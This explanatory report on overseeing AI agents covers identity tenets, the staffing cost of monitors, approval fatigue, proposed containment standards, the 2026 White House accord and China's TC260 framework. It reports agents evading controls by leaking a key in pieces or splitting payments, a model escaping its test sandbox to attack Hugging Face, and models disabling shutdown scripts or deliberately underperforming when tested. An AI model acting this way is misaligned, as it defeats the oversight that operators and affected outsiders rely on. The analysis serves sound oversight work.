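An agent's permissions may still allow actions that a person should approve first, such as sending a large payment. The company also needs to know which agent did what. If several agents use one employee's password, an investigator may never find out which of them deleted a file. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a NIST post, proposes ten principles for managing agent identities. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable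 to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary access that is easy to revoke.

The tenets also call for a record of actions that the agent cannot alter. An adviser to companies, writing in Observer, compares the risk of an agent writing the only log of its own work to the collapse of the British bank Barings in 1995. Nick Leeson ran the bank's trading in Singapore and also controlled the office that recorded his trades, which helped him hide losses of about £827 million. Internal auditors had pointed out the weakness a year earlier, but management didn't act promptly.

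Monitoring software then looks for actions outside the agent's task. The three agencies suggest planting "canaries", decoys that an agent would find only if it had exceeded its limits. They also want companies to test their own monitors by having both people and AI attack them.

When the monitor finds something serious, a person or an automated system has to stop the agent. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which is a good argument for automatic shutdown. The agencies recommend a shutdown policy for monitor failures as well as for misbehaviour. However, Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI told Business Standard that a kill switch should be the last line of defence, and that companies should limit the possible damage by giving narrow jobs to specialised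 agents.

A company can give an agent more autonomy as evidence accumulates. The Observer article recommends expanding permissions only for independently tested tasks, and expanding them less where failure would do more harm. Suppose the bill-paying agent makes 1,000 test payments without an error. If the tests resemble its future work, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At 200 payments a day, that could still mean three wrong payments in a five-day week. The company might accept this for bills under £500 to known suppliers, where the worst loss would be about £1,500 a week, but the same test wouldn't justify letting the agent make £500,000 payments.

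### What a monitor costs in staff time

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 20 are out of scope. One monitor catches 90 per cent of these but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless actions. Another catches 70 per cent but raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the harmless actions. A person needs three minutes to review each alert.

| | Sensitive monitor | Selective monitor |
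|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions caught | 18 | 14 |
| Out-of-scope actions missed | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Review time per day | About 51 hours | About 6 hours |
| Share of alerts that are genuine | 1 in 57 | 1 in 8 |

The sensitive monitor flags more genuine cases, but the company needs enough staff to review its alerts. Reviewing all 1,018 would take more than six people working eight hours each. One reviewer could get through 160 and, picking them at random, would find about three of the 18 genuine cases. With the selective monitor, the same reviewer could check every alert and find all 14 genuine cases it flags. A company that reports a 90 per cent detection rate should therefore also report its false alarms and how many alerts its staff review.

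A second, slower automatic check could make the sensitive monitor practical. If it kept 95 per cent of the genuine alerts and discarded 90 per cent of the false ones, reviewers would see about 17 genuine alerts and 100 false ones, which would again take about six hours to review. This works only if the second check can recognise what the first one flagged, and an action disguised well enough to look harmless might get past it.

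Narrower permissions may help even more. Suppose they block 15 of the 20 out-of-scope actions. If the selective monitor catches 70 per cent of the remaining five, it misses one or two a day. That is slightly fewer than the sensitive monitor missed without the new permissions, and it takes about a ninth of the review time. The estimate is a little optimistic because the actions that the permissions still allow may also be harder to spot.

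The count also doesn't measure severity. Six missed attempts to read a harmless file matter less than one missed attack on a hospital. For the worst actions, a company might reasonably accept many false alarms and have the monitor pause the agent automatically.

### When approval becomes a formality

Human approval has a similar problem with volume. Someone who has already approved hundreds of reasonable requests will probably not read the next one very carefully. Feng and colleagues call this "meaningless rubber stamping" and raise the more worrying possibility that an agent with goals of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They pose both as open questions and do not measure how often either happens.

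Convenient approval could make this worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes a system from the software company Salesforce that lets people approve an agent's requests for more permissions in Slack, a workplace messaging service. This gets the request to the right person quickly, but it also makes approving it as easy as replying to a casual message.

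The usual reply is that companies should ask for approval less often and keep it for rare, costly actions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) offers a useful way to choose them, based on whether an action can be undone. That depends on the tool and how hard the action is to reverse in practice, and a manager's authorisation doesn't change it. A company could go through an agent's tools and require approval for irreversible steps, such as deleting the last backup, and for very expensive ones. If 40 of the 100,000 daily actions needed approval and each took five minutes to review, one person could review them all in three hours and 20 minutes.

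This reply is largely right, but it depends on catching the 40 actions. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably know which of its actions are consequential, so the software that grants permissions should decide. An agent may also break a forbidden action into harmless-looking parts. ITWeb reports that an OpenAI agent published a secret access key in pieces to evade security controls. Likewise, an agent that needs approval for payments over £10,000 could make 20 payments of £900 without it. A limit on the daily total would prevent this, but someone has to anticipate the need for it.

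A company can also test whether its approvers are paying attention. An internal auditor could slip ten requests that should be refused into an approver's normal work for the week. If the approver accepts four of them, the control is not operating effectively, even if it is well designed.

### Proposals for a standard

#### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They want organisations to immediately adopt "high-assurance containment" for models capable of cyberattacks, and to disconnect these models from the internet by default (air-gapping). Under their proposal, an international body would set standards for safely giving models more access. Organisations would have to tell this body about security incidents caused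 by failed containment, and the reports would eventually become public.

Air-gapping is an attractive criterion because it is fairly easy to test. An inspector can look for cables, wireless connections and shared services without judging how clever the model is. But air-gapping also limits what the agent can do, since an agent without internet access can't book a flight or test a live website. This limitation is easier to accept in training, and OpenAI has already cut its frontier training off from the live internet. Writing a standard for agents that need a connection is harder. The letter leaves that task to the proposed body and does not settle who would inspect the companies.

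CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures. A containment standard would address such failures, which weakens his objection. The letter itself says the incidents can be seen as lapses in ordinary cybersecurity. The EU's Henna Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act is sufficient to address the risk of rogue AI systems. But lawyers dispute whether the Act covers unreleased models, and it has no harmonised standard for containment.

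The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* predicts that making containment robust will likely take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster. If so, air-gapping is a sensible stopgap for the most dangerous tests, though companies will want exceptions long before a standard is ready.

#### NIST's work on agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The centre has since replaced "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence". According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source agent protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The tenets on agent identity are a starting point for practical guides, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all of them.

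The October practices are closer to something an auditor could use. A company should test its containment by attacking it before relying on it. Before restarting agents after an incident, it should confirm that the monitors, logs, approved address lists and shutdown mechanisms work. The agencies recommend bringing in independent outside auditors, but the company organises the tests. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that work should start or resume only when the company's leadership is satisfied with the risk. The decision therefore still depends on management's judgement, as it did when OpenAI restarted work in October.

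The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page, follows instructions hidden there and attacks another company. This would not count as a control incident because an attacker gave the instructions, so the developer might treat it as an ordinary cyberattack and not report it as a failure of control. The attacked company would suffer the same damage either way. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's approach leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, but all of them are voluntary.

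Unlike NIST, AI companies have products to sell, which gives them a stake in any standard that industry leads. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that members of a NIST consortium group on agent monitoring and containment commented on the practices.

#### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA, which makes most of its money from AI chips, launched a technical system for enforcing limits on AI agents. NVIDIA (2026) argues that the web became safe because browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages, and that agents similarly need controls that sit outside them.

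The platform has two main parts. The first, OpenShell, is free, open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, denies access by default and checks the agent's requests against a policy. NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent runtime lets me define security policies* (2026) promotes these policies as plain files that compliance staff can read. The second part, Sentry, runs on a separate processor between the agent and its AI model, and NVIDIA claims it can quarantine a straying agent within milliseconds.

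An auditor can check this by reading which addresses the policy allows, having an agent try a forbidden one, and timing the response. But the company using the platform writes the policy, and the platform will enforce it even if it permits too much.

ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* reports an NVIDIA executive's claim that the platform "could have stopped" the Hugging Face break-in. The claim is plausible because OpenAI's test environment had no independent barrier once a shared internal service had failed. However, NVIDIA is judging its own product, and whether the platform would have stopped the break-in would depend on what OpenAI's policy had allowed that service to do. NVIDIA has since bought Hugging Face.

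OpenShell can be extended to other companies' chips, but Sentry requires supported hardware (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, 2026). In *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, Ashley (2026) asked in March whether OpenShell was an open standard or a product launch, and it could become both. More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, work with the platform, though ITPro did not find OpenAI among its backers. A public standard could avoid favouring NVIDIA by specifying a result that any manufacturer could meet, such as a separate barrier that stops forbidden traffic within a set time.

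#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, developed with input from companies including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Independent auditors verify whether a company meets it, and insurers have begun to base policies on it, according to the Observer article. The other proposals lack such an outside check or leave it optional.

| Proposal | What someone can test | Who tests it | Who has a commercial interest |
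|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' letter | Whether a dangerous model has any route to the internet | Undecided | Few of the signatories, who are mainly academics |
| NIST's practices and tenets | Whether permissions, logs, monitors and shutdown work | The company, preferably with outside auditors | Developers that help shape the standards |
| NVIDIA's platform | Whether it blocks what the policy forbids | The company that installs it, or its auditor | NVIDIA, which sells the hardware |
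| AIUC-1 | Whether a company meets the standard's requirements for agents | Independent auditors | Insurers, auditors, and companies that sell or use agents |

### Whether buyers and insurers can enforce a standard

The Observer article argues that companies don't have to wait for governments. The largest buyers of AI could agree on minimum contract terms, within the limits of competition law. These terms would require suppliers to provide independent test results, give access to evidence after an incident and fix controls that fail. The buyer could suspend the agent until the controls are fixed. Insurers could add pressure by refusing to cover companies that don't meet a standard, as they have done by making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a condition of cyber insurance.

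The argument is convincing for products that companies buy. A bank can refuse to connect an agent to its payment system until the supplier provides proper logs. If only 12 per cent of enterprises are comfortable giving agents broad access, a supplier that can reassure the rest has a lot to gain. A new group called PACT AI, whose members include the National Retail Federation and the Mount Sinai hospital system, is trying to organise buyers around independent verification. Such buyers could write public standards into their contracts, and the law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work on agents may influence procurement.

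Insurance will probably take longer. An insurer can easily check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, but checking whether a sandbox will contain a model that doesn't exist yet is harder. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base premiums. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, while banks have pooled more than a million records of operational losses through the association ORX. Gartner predicts that by 2029 at least 70 per cent of organisations using agents in production will have had a significant incident partly because of inadequate controls, which would give insurers much more data.

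Insurers also have a limited interest in preventing catastrophes. If a policy pays out at most £100 million, an accident that costs £5 billion is no worse for the insurer than one that costs £100 million. The insurer would have good reason to demand controls against ordinary accidents, but no financial reason to pay for extra protection against the largest ones.

The biggest gap is in testing inside AI companies. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so no customer's contract governed how OpenAI tested it. A large buyer could demand safer internal testing as a condition of buying other products. But a hospital that wants a scheduling agent has little reason to bargain over the sandbox where an AI company tests its models, and the people most at risk if a model escapes may not be customers.

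Vellante (2026) argues in *The AI control gap* that deciding whether an AI system is safe requires independent oversight with enforceable authority. He quotes Matt Calkins, head of the software company Appian, who compares AI developers to banks, which must hold enough money to protect savers before anything goes wrong. Buyers and insurers can probably get narrow permissions and reliable logs into commercial agents faster than a legislature could. But a buyer's strongest sanction is to stop buying, and that would not have halted the evaluation in July.

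## The White House accord of September 2026 and its four layers of control

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It covers what AI developers do before a model reaches any customer. The company signatories were chief executives Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), along with OpenAI president Greg Brockman and xAI founder Elon Musk. The accord fits on one page and is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

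### The four layers

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises to put "robust internal controls" on its models during both training and deployment. These controls should monitor what the models can do, and how well they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Because the promise covers training, a company could not argue that unreleased models are exempt, as it might under the EU's AI Act.

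An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The layers resemble the three lines model but don't match it exactly.

| Layer of the accord | Closest place in the three lines model | Main difference |
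|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line | The accord does not separate those who run a model from those who set limits on it |
| Internal team | Second or third line | The team also has to ensure that problems get fixed, which is normally management's job |
| External auditor or evaluator | Outside the three lines | None |
| Independent board committee | Above the three lines | The accord does not give the committee power to stop a run or a release |

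The internal team is the hardest to place. The passage on the board committee mentions "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the drafters had internal audit in mind. But a team that designs the repair for a faulty monitor would later have to audit its own work. A company can avoid this by making an engineering manager responsible for the repair and having the team confirm that it works. Even then, the company could satisfy all four layers without having a chief risk officer or anyone else whose job is to challenge the research staff before they act.

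Both the team and the outside auditor have to judge whether controls are "operating as intended", which auditors treat as a separate question from whether the controls are well designed. If the engineers in the earlier example never meant to block the kind of traffic that got through their gateway, the gateway was operating as intended. A good auditor would object that the gap breaks the promise to keep models out of other people's systems, but a company could hire an auditor on narrower terms and still claim to have followed the text.

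### The deadlines set in December

The accord contains no dates. Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set them, and the White House issued a statement, which CNA quotes in a Reuters report. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the passage on technical controls more fully. The promises vary in strength.

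| Deadline | What the companies should have done | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for their controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim" |

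It is odd that the meeting is only an aim, since holding a meeting is much easier than building a monitoring system. The roadmap is a firmer promise, but only to announce a plan. The statement as quoted sets no date for the controls or the first audit report.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably use. They could spend January commenting on drafts of the standards, which might improve the drafts, but an auditor who helps write a company's standards is less independent when judging them later.

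#### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) names four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

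The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. That period, counted from the announcement, ends on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline. Before finishing the report, the force's members can therefore ask whether each company has met its deadlines.

However, the force's task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. It is not a regulator, and its task might make it hesitate to criticise a leading American company for missing a safety deadline.

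### What the six companies already had

The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The amount of new work varies by company.

| Company | Already in place | What it has added, or what the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Responsible Scaling Officer, and a trust that elects some of the directors | Accenture as its first embedded evaluator; the trust is not a board committee |
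| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee that can halt a release | Agreements with four outside assessors in November |
| Google | A body that must accept a safety case before general release | How an auditor would cover models still in testing |
| Meta | A rule that development stops when a model reaches "critical" | Who outside Meta would check that it stops |
| xAI | Release limits based on test scores | Whether the committee would come from the board of SpaceX, which now owns xAI |
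| Nvidia | A platform for limiting other companies' agents | Which of Nvidia's own models the accord covers |

OpenAI is probably closest to having the board committee. It is less clear that its four outside assessors count as the accord's external auditor, because none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI could expand one of its agreements with them to include this check, or hire a fifth firm.

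At Anthropic the doubt concerns independence, because the accord does not indicate whether Accenture's other business with the company disqualifies it.

The internal team is likely to be the largest change for the industry, because most of the safety frameworks in the SaferAI study made no commitment to internal audit. A company without such a team had about three months from the signing to form one, and could easily meet the deadline by giving existing safety staff a new title. Those staff would then be checking controls that they or their close colleagues had built.

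### How the accord compares with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure said in MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that the structure mirrors how organisations already manage financial and cybersecurity risk. The closest American parallel is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the company's financial reports. Under Section 404, management assesses every year whether its controls over financial reporting are effective, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion. Management and auditors usually judge the controls against the COSO framework.

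The accord is more explicit than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in one respect, because it gives an internal team a definite job. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *The IIA Calls for Modernizing SOX to Strengthen Investor Protection* (2026) criticises the act for neither defining nor formally recognising internal auditing, even though companies rely on it to comply. On most other points, the accord is much weaker than the act.

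| | Sarbanes-Oxley | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A recognised control framework, with accounting rules that define an error | "Robust" controls that operate "as intended" |
| Choice of auditor | The board's audit committee hires a registered firm that meets independence rules | The company chooses, with no rules on qualifications or independence |
| Publication | The conclusions appear in the annual report | Not required |
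| Penalties | Regulators can punish companies and auditors | None |

#### Criteria

COSO's framework is quite general, and adopting it for AI would not settle how many escape attempts a sandbox should withstand. It works in financial reporting partly because accounting rules define what counts as an error and auditors have ways to decide how large an error must be to matter. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $2 billion, an auditor might start from the common rule of thumb of 5 per cent of that profit and treat errors above $100 million as material. A control that could let through a $300 million error would then be a material weakness, and the company would have to disclose it.

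AI companies have no agreed definition of a serious control failure. If an agent got into a hospital's server and read one file, the financial loss might be close to zero, but this could still be the most serious control failure of the year. A standard for auditing AI controls would need its own definition, probably based on what the agent could have done as well as on the damage it did.

#### Independence

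Avani Desai runs Schellman, the audit firm whose certification arm issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. One might hire a firm for a week to inspect a single gateway that the firm itself had designed, while the other might give a firm with no ties to it six months to examine its logs. Both could announce that an independent auditor had assessed their controls.

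Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and methods, and independent checks on the quality of audits. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but her example doesn't depend on that. Another auditor's commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Without rules, a developer comparing two quotes has little reason to pay for the more thorough audit.

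Sarbanes-Oxley addresses this by barring auditors from keeping a client's books or running its internal audit, and by having independent directors choose the auditor. The six companies could copy the second rule immediately by having the new board committees hire the auditors. But the auditors are due by the end of December and the committees need not meet until the end of January, so management will probably choose the auditors.

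#### Publication

The National Law Review observes that the public may have to rely on the companies' own statements about whether they passed. Companies have a fair reason to withhold some detail, because a full report on a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies publish the auditor's opinion and any material weaknesses but not the working papers. An AI developer could make a similar compromise by publishing the audit's scope, its conclusion, and any serious weakness after fixing it.

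#### Penalties

Financial auditors can face penalties for poor work as well as for dishonesty. In August 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a new unit to pursue accounting fraud and misconduct by auditors, according to Mondaq's *How 2 SEC Financial Report Initiatives May Clash In Practice*. In Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*, an SEC official gave an audit without the required second reviewer as an example of the failures the agency looks for. The system has weaknesses, and the SEC has cut the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, but an auditor who skips a required step still risks a fine or a court case.

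An AI company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it but may face one elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the FTC might punish a company for breaking a public promise. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's records, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the agent's developer had no internal team when its six largest rivals had promised one.

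The December deadlines make both routes more plausible. The FTC would have trouble proving that a company's controls were not "robust", but it could easily establish whether the company had hired an auditor by 31 December. The board meeting would be harder to enforce because the companies promised only to aim for it.

### The commitments of 2023 and what became of them

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made similar voluntary commitments to President Biden. According to CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven*, they promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release, restrict access to unreleased models, reward people who found flaws, and share information about risks. Nvidia and other companies joined later, so all of the six companies in the 2026 accord except xAI had already made these commitments. Amazon and Microsoft made them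 in 2023 but are not among the six.

Companies have a mixed record of fulfilling the Biden-era voluntary commitments. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review by *MIT Technology Review* a year after the signing, which found some progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity, insider threats, research on risks to society and watermarking. The companies had more to do on publicly reporting what their systems could do and on giving outsiders ways to report problems. The 2026 accord could easily repeat this pattern of more progress on internal work than on informing outsiders, because it does not require anyone to publish anything.

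It is also unclear how much the pledge accomplished. FedScoop cautions that companies may have done some of this work anyway, because red-teaming also helps them find embarrassing faults before customers do. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories in November 2024 whether they would keep their promises after Trump took office, only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. It was not obvious that a promise made to one president still applied under the next, and the 2026 accord has the same weakness.

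The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in two ways. It requires someone to test the company's own controls, while the earlier commitments mainly concerned the testing of models. It also gives the board a defined role, which makes it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them about a problem. Both agreements promise to develop shared standards, but the Frontier Model Forum, founded in the same month as the 2023 commitments, has not produced a pass mark for containment in more than three years.

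### The argument over self-policing

Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg thought the accord should give people more confidence in the technology and called it "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Amodei was more guarded, telling reporters at the White House that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

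Academics also disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

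OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra though no law required it to, so Pascal goes too far if he means that voluntary controls achieve nothing. But he is right about the race. A company that finds a serious fault two weeks before a launch bears all the losses from a delay, while much of the benefit goes to people the fault might have harmed. An internal team can find the fault and a board committee can hear about it without changing these incentives.

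OpenAI has asked for more than the accord provides. In a June statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that safety frameworks should come "through democratic institutions". On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Signing a voluntary accord 20 days later was consistent with that position, because the text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. National rules might also benefit OpenAI commercially if they replaced differing state laws. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, contains many of the accord's principles, including outside evaluation. Illinois already requires annual audits, and California passed laws in October to validate AI auditors.

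### Should companies write the standards for their own audits?

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The December statement refers to "minimum internal standards", which could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each. If each company writes its own, an outsider can learn little from the word "minimum".

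The result of an audit can depend on how the standard defines a failure. Suppose that in 2,000 test runs a company's agents try 30 times to reach a forbidden address, get through three times and cause no damage. An honest auditor would report no failures if the standard counts only damage to outsiders, three if it counts unauthorised connections, and 30 if it counts attempts that should have triggered an investigation. A standard that excluded harmless connections would also have excluded the warning that OpenAI's staff had in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

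The companies have a good claim to take part, because they know which escape routes their agents have tried and can revise a test in weeks. The National Law Review also raises the concern that technical rules written by a government could quickly become obsolete. The Cato Institute likes that companies could choose an auditor without a government licence, but it asks who would decide whether controls are "robust" and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action.

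Private standards can work, and COSO's framework is an example. Accounting and finance associations wrote it, including one that represents finance executives, whose own work the controls cover. But the SEC accepts such a framework only if the body that wrote it followed a proper procedure and circulated it widely for public comment. Auditors used to set most of the rules for auditing public companies, until Congress transferred that power to the PCAOB after Enron. Prickett (2026), in *PCAOB publishes agendas for setting standards and rules following first public consultation*, reports that the PCAOB now consults the public even on which standards to work on next.

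A closed group of six could face objections that have little to do with safety. Crowell & Moring warns that joint standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Smaller developers could have to follow rules they had no part in writing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they were already unhappy in August, when the government kept its AI rulebook private after meeting the largest companies. A company could also write a requirement that a business with thousands of engineers can easily afford but that would ruin one with 50.

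It would be sensible for developers to propose the tests, where their knowledge matters most. An outside body would then, after public comment, decide what counts as a failure and how much evidence a company needs to pass, because companies' conflict of interest is greatest over the pass mark. Companies could begin without a new law by publishing their draft standards before the January deadline, although this would leave the public only a few weeks to comment.

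## China's safety framework, agent standards and industry convention

The six companies that signed the American accord plan to set the standards for their own audits. In China, the state has a larger role in setting standards. A national standards committee publishes a list of AI risks and safeguards, government agencies have issued guidelines and technical standards for agents, and companies have added pledges. Most of these documents are voluntary, but one in preparation would be mandatory for every developer of AI agents.

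### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) China's most influential AI standards body. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the country's annual cybersecurity week.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, guided work on the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The drafters included the regulator's own data and technology centre, research institutes and companies. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, puts the number of organisations at 26. Companies will also help write the American standards, but those in China worked under a regulator that could ask for something stricter.

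Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. A company can depart from it without breaking a law, but may have to explain the departure to an inspector who uses the framework as a checklist.

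TC260 sets out five principles:

- encourage innovation, but act promptly on risks to the public, national security or human survival;
- match safeguards to the level of risk, and keep adjusting them;
- combine technical measures with management, and make clear what developers, service providers and users are each responsible for;
- cooperate with other countries on rules and standards;
- make AI trustworthy in use and prevent loss of control.

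The first principle relies on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision and have some room to make mistakes. (These are different from the technical sandboxes that isolate an agent from other machines.) OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 adds entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which a company is exempt from liability. Such an exemption could make companies more willing to admit failures, but it would be hard to justify if it covered harm to people who never agreed to take part.

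#### How TC260 grades risk

TC260 grades a system's risk by its use, its level of intelligence and how widely people use it. There are five risk levels, according to OhmyNews, and more detailed rules for each industry are to follow.

An agent that orders supplies poses little risk if one office uses it to buy paper. If a hospital uses it to order drugs, a mistake could harm a patient, and if 5,000 hospitals use it, one faulty update could harm patients in all of them. The risk would rise again if the company selling the agent replaced its model with one that decides for itself what to buy, even if the use and scale stayed the same.

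American safety frameworks depend much more than Chinese ones on what a model is capable of. OhmyNews similarly describes the US as concerned with how powerful a model is and China with what it does. For products already on sale, the Chinese approach seems better, because a moderately capable agent can do great damage in the wrong job.

The grading fits unreleased models less well. A model in testing may have no customers and no settled use, so it could rate low on two of the three measures. OpenAI's research model was in this position when it attacked Hugging Face. The grading would work for such a model only if a high level of intelligence were enough to place it at a high risk level.

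### How the treatment of loss of control changed

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 and Version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) describes Version 2.0 as a significant upgrade. The table draws on Wen's account of the changes and on CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

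| Version | Main emphasis | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Risks within AI systems and risks from their use | A possible future in which AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power |
| 2.0 (2025) | Wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0 (2026) | Agents and robots | Behaviour that industry has already reported, as well as the long-term danger |

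Version 3.0 adds specific examples. In one, a model ordered to shut down kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script. In another, models that noticed they were being tested deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. In a third, models broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 names no companies and attributes the examples to industry reports, so they are not independent evidence that the events happened. But the third example closely resembles the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer.

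TC260 lists this behaviour among the flaws of models themselves, alongside made-up answers, and warns that it puts in doubt whether people can control a system, interrupt it and trust its evaluations. This is an improvement for anyone designing internal controls, because a company can test whether its model obeys a shutdown command, whereas it can't usefully test whether the model will one day compete with humanity for power. Even a perfect score would need some caution, because a model that recognises tests might obey only during them.

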